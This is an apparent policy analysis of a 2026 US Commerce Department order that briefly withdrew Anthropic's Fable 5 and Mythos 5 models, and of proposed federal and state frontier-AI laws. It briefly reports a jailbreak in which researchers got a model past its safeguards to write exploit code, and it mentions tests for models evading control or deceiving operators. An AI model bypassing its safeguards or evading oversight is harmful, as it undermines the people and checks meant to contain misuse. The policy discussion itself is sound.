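The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. In it, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction did not apply to Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The company's other models stayed online.

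### The talks and the return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington on 15 June but reached no agreement that day, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and he also allowed access for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day.

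By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse.

Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

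- to provide early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release
- to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly
- to supply staff and computing power for joint security research
- to help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry

It is unclear which of these, if any, the government required. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment on "protocols and standards" without elaborating, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

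### How an export law reached people in the United States

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Under its "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. An Indian engineer working in California on a temporary visa counts as a foreign person, but a US citizen or lawful permanent resident does not.

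BIS can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. It doesn't have to publish the letter or ask for public comment first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Before the June 2026 order, it had never used one so broadly.

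Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep American technology from military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing that such agencies would use them. But the firm knows of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner.

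Lawyers also disagree about whether using a model counts as an export at all. The table draws on two analyses, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

| What the foreign person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| A copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up | Probably, because anyone with enough computing power could run the copy |
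| Direct access to the weights as an employee in the United States | Probably a deemed export |
| Answers from a model that stays on Anthropic's servers | Doubtful, because the user never sees the weights or the code |
| An answer that would help someone make a cyberweapon | Arguably, if the rules already control the weapon |

Most of the order depended on doubtful authority, because nearly all of Anthropic's customers only receive answers from its servers. BIS had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

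The government's best reply would be that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the argument is unlikely to succeed because the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable form of a program, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

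No court ruled on the order. Legion, a legal technology start-up with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it cancelled but dropped the case once access returned, according to a notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). In November a BIS rule tightened controls on advanced chips and on remote access to computing power, and removed an earlier control on model weights that BIS had never enforced (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). To stop another frontier model, officials would probably have to send another private letter.

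### The government's reasons

The administration explained its decision mostly through the press. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public defence. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails that kept the public from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said the administration then asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when he refused. Sacks argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be a minor matter, and that Anthropic had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon.

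An official told Axios that the administration had left other companies' models alone because none was more capable than Mythos. The official said any future model at that level would have to go through the administration, which wanted to make sure its own defences were ready. An unnamed source told Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nobody has publicly confirmed the suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had not raised it when they discussed the jailbreak with the company.

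The concern was more reasonable than Anthropic acknowledged. Even a minor bypass shows that the safeguards have gaps, and an attacker might find a more serious gap before Anthropic did. The company also had strong reasons to call the problem small, since it had just launched the model and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

But the evidence that has come out since supports Anthropic on the bypass itself. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave Moussouris the report,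 so neither the tests nor her assessment is fully independent, but the government has not published anything that contradicts them.

### Who checked the evidence

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a congresswoman asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the American testing centre. His answer, as S&P Global (2026) reported it, leaves unclear whether CAISI had examined the bypass before Lutnick signed the letter. Anthropic says that CAISI later tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which Lutnick had judged inadequate, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

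The government may also have changed its mind within three days. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios' source said only that officials knew about the release and did not object. In either case, taking part in government testing gave the company little protection.

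Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. One department could therefore shut down a product used worldwide without convincing anyone else in government that the danger was real.

### The lack of a standard or an appeal

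The government did not have to publish its reasons, and the letter stayed secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The letter cited a general risk, foreign military intelligence, but gave no evidence for it. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the bypass. The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but an application seeks permission under the order and does not challenge it. German courts had ruled against the order to close the Biblis reactor because officials skipped a hearing, and a call with a 90-minute deadline hardly gave Anthropic a better chance to respond.

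The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers formal approval of AI models deeply flawed but calls this process "somehow worse". An agency like the FDA has to decide on technical grounds, give public reasons and allow an appeal. In this case, nobody outside the government knew what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato wants Congress to set clear rules that apply only to significant risks.

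Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, and what would end the restriction. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for identifying an emerging technology. A well-designed emergency power would have required officials to answer most of these basic questions within days of the order.

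Secrecy also made it impossible to dispel the suspicion that the order was revenge. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection, but published technical evidence would have been a much better answer.

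### Whether the order reduced any risk

The shutdown prevented anyone from misusing the two models while they were offline. It probably did little to counter the technique Amazon had found, since people could get the same results from models that were still available. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no harm from any bypass of Fable 5, but the model had been public for only three days, so this does not prove that an attack was unlikely.

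The order also set back security work. Trusted organisations were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their systems, and they lost access to it for two weeks even though Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. He restored Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards, which suggests he could have left it with its trusted users from the start.

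Export law was poorly suited to the danger because it controls who receives a technology. The letter barred a British hospital's security team from using Fable 5 but left an American criminal free to use it. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign employees could keep out the researchers needed to fix the problem. An order to block all hacking-related requests until Anthropic had repaired the classifier would have been narrower and more useful.

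Any lasting benefit may come from changes in how companies behave. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the testing scheme that Trump's order of 2 June had described as voluntary. One person familiar with the events called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Earlier testing could catch dangerous flaws, but a company that fears a shutdown may become less willing to tell the government about minor ones.

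### What the episode proves about speed

The June order is strong evidence that a government can restrict a frontier model within days without passing a new law. It worked partly because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled or could cut off, and because the company obeyed an order whose legality was doubtful. A similar order could not recall an open-weight model or stop a company from testing a dangerous model with American staff.

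Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Before the letter arrived, Amodei had also asked for outside assessment and protection against political favouritism.

A statute could keep most of the order's speed by letting officials suspend a model at once. It could also require them to show the company their evidence within a few days, and end the suspension automatically unless independent testers confirmed the danger. The main technical dispute in June was whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. Testers with access to Amazon's report could probably have settled that in less than the 18 days the controls lasted.

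## American frontier AI laws and bills: testing, audits or a pause until a regulator exists

Congress has not yet passed a law letting officials suspend a frontier model, but several bills would regulate such models. Three of them differ widely on what should happen before a regulator is ready. S. 2938 would require developers to submit models for government testing. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to document their risks, make the largest ones hire licensed private verifiers, and give the commerce secretary an emergency power. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks.

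| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | The same, with heavier duties for richer developers | Models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and any superintelligence |
| Default | A developer that takes part in testing may release its model | A developer may release its model if it publishes a report on it | Training and new releases stop |
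| Who decides | The developer, with advice from the Department of Energy | The developer, unless the commerce secretary intervenes | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Trigger for a restriction | Refusal to take part or hand over materials | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Enactment of the law |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day for most violations; up to $10 million a day and 10 years in prison for defying an emergency order | Up to 20 years in prison; companies could lose the right to operate |
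| Appeal | None | A hearing in the Commerce Department, then the federal courts | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Sunset | Seven years | None, though emergency orders expire | None for the ban; the pause ends when the department and its rules are ready |

### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme. The department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so they already have staff used to secret work.

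The testers would attack a model's safeguards as a skilled criminal or foreign agent might. They would estimate how likely the model was to escape human control, deceive its operators or help an adversary make weapons. A developer would have to give them the model's code, weights and training data on request, and could not release the model if it refused. The American testing centre gets only what developers agree to share.

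A developer that cooperated could release the model whatever the tests found, and would not have to wait for them to finish. The department would send it a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but the bill sets no pass mark and does not require anyone to follow the advice. Even if the testers found that a model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the developer could lawfully put it on sale the same day it received their report.

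The energy secretary might still be able to delay the release of a worrying model, because a developer must supply any material "necessary to carry out the program" and the secretary could repeatedly ask for more. That would amount to a veto with no standard, deadline or appeal. These omissions were also the main faults of the June order against Anthropic.

The best argument for S. 2938 is that Congress would learn what needed regulating before it chose permanent rules. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a lasting system, which might include licences or a new agency, and then update the plan every year. British ministers learned similarly from the Dunlop committee before they wrote the Medicines Act. But the drug companies had promised to accept that committee's verdicts, and S. 2938 includes no such promise from AI developers. Congress could largely meet this objection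 by adding a short list of severe dangers that a developer must fix before release.

The bill also authorises no money for the tests, although good ones are expensive.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The duties the bill would impose depend on the developer's size.

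| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send officials regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
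| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

The annual auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework. A company could pass that audit by writing a weak framework and following it, so the verifier would judge the framework itself. The verifiers and the regular summaries would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act does not clearly cover.

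Under the size limits, a start-up that had spent $15 billion on a very capable model but had not begun to sell it would not need an auditor or a verifier, even though low revenue does not make a model less dangerous.

The computing threshold would also be hard to correct. Officials could raise it but not lower it as training became cheaper. S. 2938 would let the energy secretary propose a broader or narrower definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

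### Licensed private verifiers

A verifier, which the bill calls an "independent verification organization", would need a licence from a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. To get one, it would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and explain how it would assess developers. Developers would have to give it access to their staff, systems and unredacted records.

At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the developer and the government at the same time, making it harder for the developer to get the findings softened before the government sees them. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it would fix any faults, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report.

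This is delegation, but with better safeguards than the FAA had when Boeing's own employees checked its aircraft. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified lacked adequate protection, unless the verifier had found the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to report problems. But each developer would choose its own verifier, and a strict verifier might lose business. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

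The standard that verifiers must apply is harder to defend, because they would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The FDA judges a drug for a particular disease, but a verifier might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of an engineered pandemic. There is no reliable estimate of either, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

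A bad report would not automatically stop a release. The under secretary could write rules on when a developer must correct a fault, but the bill does not specify their content. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

### The commerce secretary's emergency power

The secretary could suspend all or part of a model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model would have to do so by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The bill calls a risk imminent if it is "present or impending".

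The secretary could act quickly by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if there was no time. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. At the hearing, the secretary would have to share the evidence and justify the order.

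A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons. That order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

LawAI, a legal research group, called for a statute like this after the government used legally questionable powers in June without giving the company due process. It was writing about an earlier draft, but its point applies equally to the July text. Under the FRONTIER Act, Howard Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the restriction and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. He could also have restricted public access to Fable 5 while letting trusted users keep Mythos 5.

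Courts still could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended without a court considering the evidence. Before court review, the developer could be heard only by the secretary who issued the order or an officer the secretary had chosen.

Anthropic might also have found it harder to use its main defence, which was that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. The bill excludes harm from publicly available information, but only if people can get that information from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This condition makes sense if several companies have released equally dangerous models, since otherwise each could excuse itself by pointing to the others. But it could also let officials single out one company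 for an ability that all its competitors' models share.

According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the section would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Another letter like Lutnick's would be unenforceable if it rested substantially on that kind of risk. Officials could try to avoid the rule by citing another reason, such as foreign espionage, and a court would have to decide what their real reason was.

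### Whether the new office could cope

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would take effect the day the bill became law, before the experts needed to use it well were in place. Within 180 days, the under secretary's office would have to consult the public and write rules for risk frameworks, verifiers and changes to models. It would also have to set up confidential systems for reporting incidents and risks. The bill provides no general funding for this work, and its registration fees would cover only the cost of registration. It also gives no role to the American testing centre, which already has some of the necessary staff.

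Even if the office met its deadline and licensed a verifier that same day, the largest developers would have another year to hire one, so the first verification report might arrive two years after the law passed. Until then, the secretary would depend mainly on what developers chose to reveal, incident reports and help from other agencies.

One clause could make this worse by requiring the secretary to prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department had published methods for making one. The department could therefore restrict models with less evidence if it never published any methods. Congress could fix this by requiring an assessment before every final order and funding the testing centre to produce it.

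Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) takes a similarly mixed view. Still, the bill would let the United States lawfully stop a dangerous model almost at once without stopping all the others. That is a considerable advantage over S. 2938 for a government with no regulator.

### A pause until a new department is ready

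Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered model until a new department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Developers also could not deploy any covered model they had not yet released.

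After the pause, companies would need government authorisation to develop advanced models and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it. A board of outside experts would advise the department.

Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should take the gamble. The employees' support is some evidence that the danger is real, though not proof, because they have seen the work from the inside and may lose money if it stops.

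The best argument for the bill is that a pause would give a new regulator time to catch up with companies. Under S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, companies would go on building more capable models while officials recruited staff and wrote rules, so the regulator might always be behind. A pause would also give developers, who now have little reason to want a strong regulator, a powerful reason to help the department open quickly.

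The main objection to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is that its central definition is hard to apply. The definition includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say that today's best models already meet this test. The Standard describes the House bill more narrowly, as covering AI that surpasses people in most fields, but officials would still have to choose which fields to count and which people to compare the AI with. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvement across many abilities had gone too far.

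The bill also bans AI capable of planning and carrying out the overthrow of humanity. No one could safely test for this by letting a model try, so officials would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as hacking and deception.

S. 2938 defines superintelligence almost as loosely as the Sanders and Casar bill does. A mistake in S. 2938 would do little harm because its definition only sets what the Department of Energy studies, while the definition in the Sanders and Casar bill could determine whether an executive goes to prison. Congress could reduce the problem by letting the department publish a list of forbidden abilities, with tests for each, before the criminal penalties applied.

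The public would also lose a great deal from the pause, including the improvements that new models might have brought to doctors, scientists and programmers. The pause would apply from 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold at which the EU imposes stricter duties but lets developers continue. Models already on sale would apparently remain available, but if developers could not modify them, they might be unable to correct dangerous behaviour discovered during the pause. An exception for safety repairs would be an easy improvement.

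The pause ends when certain conditions are met, with no fixed date. A president who disliked AI could prolong it by delaying staff appointments, while one who disliked the pause could approve a few weak rules and declare the department ready. Japan's reactor restarts show that meeting such conditions can take many years. Requiring Congress to vote on an extension on a fixed date would make someone accountable for the delay.

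Sanders also wants an agreement with China, which he compares to the nuclear treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The sponsors' summary lists international agreements as a goal of American policy, but the domestic pause would start whether or not one is reached.

### A model finished six months after enactment

Suppose each of the three bills became law on 1 March 2027. On 1 September, a very large developer finishes training a model, using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and wants to sell it immediately.

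Under S. 2938, the testing programme should have opened by 30 May. The company could release the model if it had joined the programme and handed over what the testers requested, even if they had found a serious danger. Congress would not receive the plan for permanent rules until late February 2028.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to publish a report on the model before or at release, but would not need anyone's approval to release it. It would not have to publish a risk framework, be audited or register until March 2028, and a verifier might come even later. The government's own rules would not have been due until 28 August.

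If new evidence alarmed the commerce secretary, however, a provisional order could stop the release on 1 September. The company could ask for a hearing until 11 September and would have a decision by 11 October. The restriction would end by 16 October unless the secretary had replaced it with a final order.

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the company could not lawfully have finished the model unless the new department had opened and authorised the work within six months. That is very unlikely, because the government would have to create a cabinet department, recruit scarce experts and write its rules in that time. Training would have had to stop on 1 March. The company could keep selling models it had released before that date, but the people responsible could face prison if it had secretly finished the new one.

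If all three laws applied at once, the pause would prevent a company from releasing its model, since neither of the other laws gives it a right to do so. The company would still have to take part in the Department of Energy's tests. Testers could usefully study a model left unfinished when the pause began, provided that running the tests did not count as further development.

### What state laws already require

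California and New York have already passed laws with documentation duties like those in the FRONTIER Act. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

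Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in spring 2026 to increase transparency and accountability for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

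California has also moved towards independent checks. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models. This was an early version of the idea behind the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. The Los Angeles Times reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

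The California and New York laws create a record that a prosecutor, journalist or future regulator can use, but they depend heavily on what a developer tells the state. Neither law requires the state's approval before a release. The leading developers already have to write frameworks under these laws, so the FRONTIER Act's framework requirement would change less than its verifiers and emergency power would.

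### Whether federal law should override the states

Many technology companies want federal preemption, in which one set of national rules would override state laws on the same subject. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

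The total also includes AI laws of every kind. Few of them cover frontier models, and New York largely copied California, so developers of these models face far fewer differences between state rules. A developer that can meet the stricter of the two states' deadlines for reporting incidents will usually meet the other. The burden could grow if more states passed laws and their rules began to conflict, so a national standard would have some value.

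Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws without setting such a standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on those laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with AI laws deemed "onerous" ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

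Political pressure can have a similar effect without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill that would have required the largest developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

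Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, released in June 2026, would have frozen many state AI rules for three years. It paired the freeze with national duties on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and private verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Within weeks, 203 legislators from 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling", meaning that states could no longer add stricter rules.

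The July version of the FRONTIER Act dropped the general freeze. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

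It is unclear whether "new" would spare laws already in force, because the clause stops states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them. If it overrode existing laws, California's duties could end as soon as the FRONTIER Act passed, a year before large developers had to publish their federal frameworks. Officials would then receive less information while setting up the new office. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" but asked Congress to keep state laws in place until the federal replacements were ready. Keeping those laws would add little burden for developers, because they already comply with them.

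On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would set a minimum standard and leave more protective state laws in force. This change would close most of the gap but could start new disputes over which state laws are more protective. For example, a state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but no outside audits. The simplest solution would be to compare the two laws duty by duty.

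### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of the three bills had become law by early December. Hawley's S. 2938 and the Senate version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The House version went to the Oversight Committee, and the FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

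Sanders plans to do that in January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she may go ahead without him. Her new version would protect stricter state laws and add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Losing Obernolte would make it harder to attract Republicans, but many Democrats would not accept the July text.

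Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass a narrower bill before then. His AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. He and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would probably not have applied to that attack, which came from an internal test of an unreleased model. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

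Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for safety rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Even if united, Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House on the current count and 11 more in the Senate. A testing or audit law with Republican sponsors therefore has a much better chance than a general pause.

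## Speed: how long each order takes and when a halt is worth its cost

Supporters of the three American bills make different assumptions about how long it takes to restrict a technology, build an assessment body and end a halt. The table shows how long these steps took in earlier cases. Times run from the event that prompted the order or law, or from the order or law itself where no single event prompted it.

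| Case | Trigger | First binding restriction | Working assessment body | End of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American medicines, 1937 | Deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide | 8 months | Already existed | Permanent |
| British medicines, 1962 | Thalidomide | About 9 years | Under 2 years | Permanent |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists' own warning | 23 months, after a voluntary halt | 7 months | Voluntary halt ended after 7 months |
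| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 | Hearing on Harvard's planned laboratory | 2 weeks | Under 6 months | 7 months |
| German reactors, 2011 | Fukushima | Days | Partly existed | Became permanent |
| Japanese reactors, 2011 | Fukushima | As each reactor stopped for inspection | New regulator, in place before the 2015 restarts | 4 years for the first reactors; most were still off after almost 15 |
| Virus research, 2014 | White House order after laboratory lapses | At once | 38 months | 38 months |
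| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 | Lion Air crash | Under 5 months, after a second crash | Already existed | More than 18 months |
| British AI institute, 2023 | Concern about advanced AI | None after 3 years | About a year or less | Nothing to lift |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | The law's entry into force | 6 months for banned uses, 12 for frontier models | 22 months for the scientific panel | Permanent |
| Pathogen research, 2025 | Presidential order | At once | None after 18 months | Still in force |
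| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Amazon's call to officials | 1 day | Already existed | 18 days |

Officials acted within days or weeks when they already had some power over the activity. Germany licensed its reactors, the White House paid for the virus research, and the Commerce Department could at least claim that export law covered Anthropic's models. When officials needed a new law, they waited eight months in the United States, where Congress had a medicines bill ready, and about nine years in Britain. How soon a restriction begins therefore depends mainly on the powers a government already has, whichever step it prefers to take first.

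Building an assessment body took from a few months, for the residents' board in Cambridge, to more than three years, for the American committee on dangerous viruses. But having a body in place does not guarantee a short halt. The 737 MAX stayed grounded for more than 18 months under one of the world's most experienced regulators.

Halts also tend to last longer than officials expect. Four of these cases had an expected end, and all four overran. Cambridge planned a three-month halt that lasted seven. The FAA had expected a software fix for the MAX by July 2019, but the aircraft was still grounded more than a year later. Germany's oldest reactors were supposed to close for a few months but never reopened. The 2025 order gave officials 120 days to write a policy on dangerous pathogens, but funding was still suspended more than 18 months later.

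These twelve well-known cases cannot give a reliable average, and they are better evidence of how timetables slip than of which order is safer. Disasters produce inquiries and archives, but a halt that ministers considered and rejected leaves few records, and nobody writes the history of an accident that a good assessment prevented. The timings also depend on the starting dates, since counting the 1938 Act from the first deaths leaves out five years of argument in Congress. Governments tend to impose halts when they are already frightened, so a long halt may reflect a hard problem more than a bad procedure.

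### A simple model of the cost of waiting

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose there is a chance *p* that a system is dangerous. If it is, each month of use carries a chance *h* of a harm of size *L*. Use also brings an expected benefit of *B* a month. Officials can let use continue during an assessment that takes *T*<sub>a</sub> months, or halt use for *T*<sub>r</sub> months and assess the system in that time. Assume they reach the same decision either way.

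The chance that a dangerous system does its harm before the assessment ends is 1 − e^(−*h* × *T*<sub>a</sub>). Halting is therefore better when

*p* × *L* × (1 − e^(−*h* × *T*<sub>a</sub>)) > *B* × *T*<sub>r</sub>

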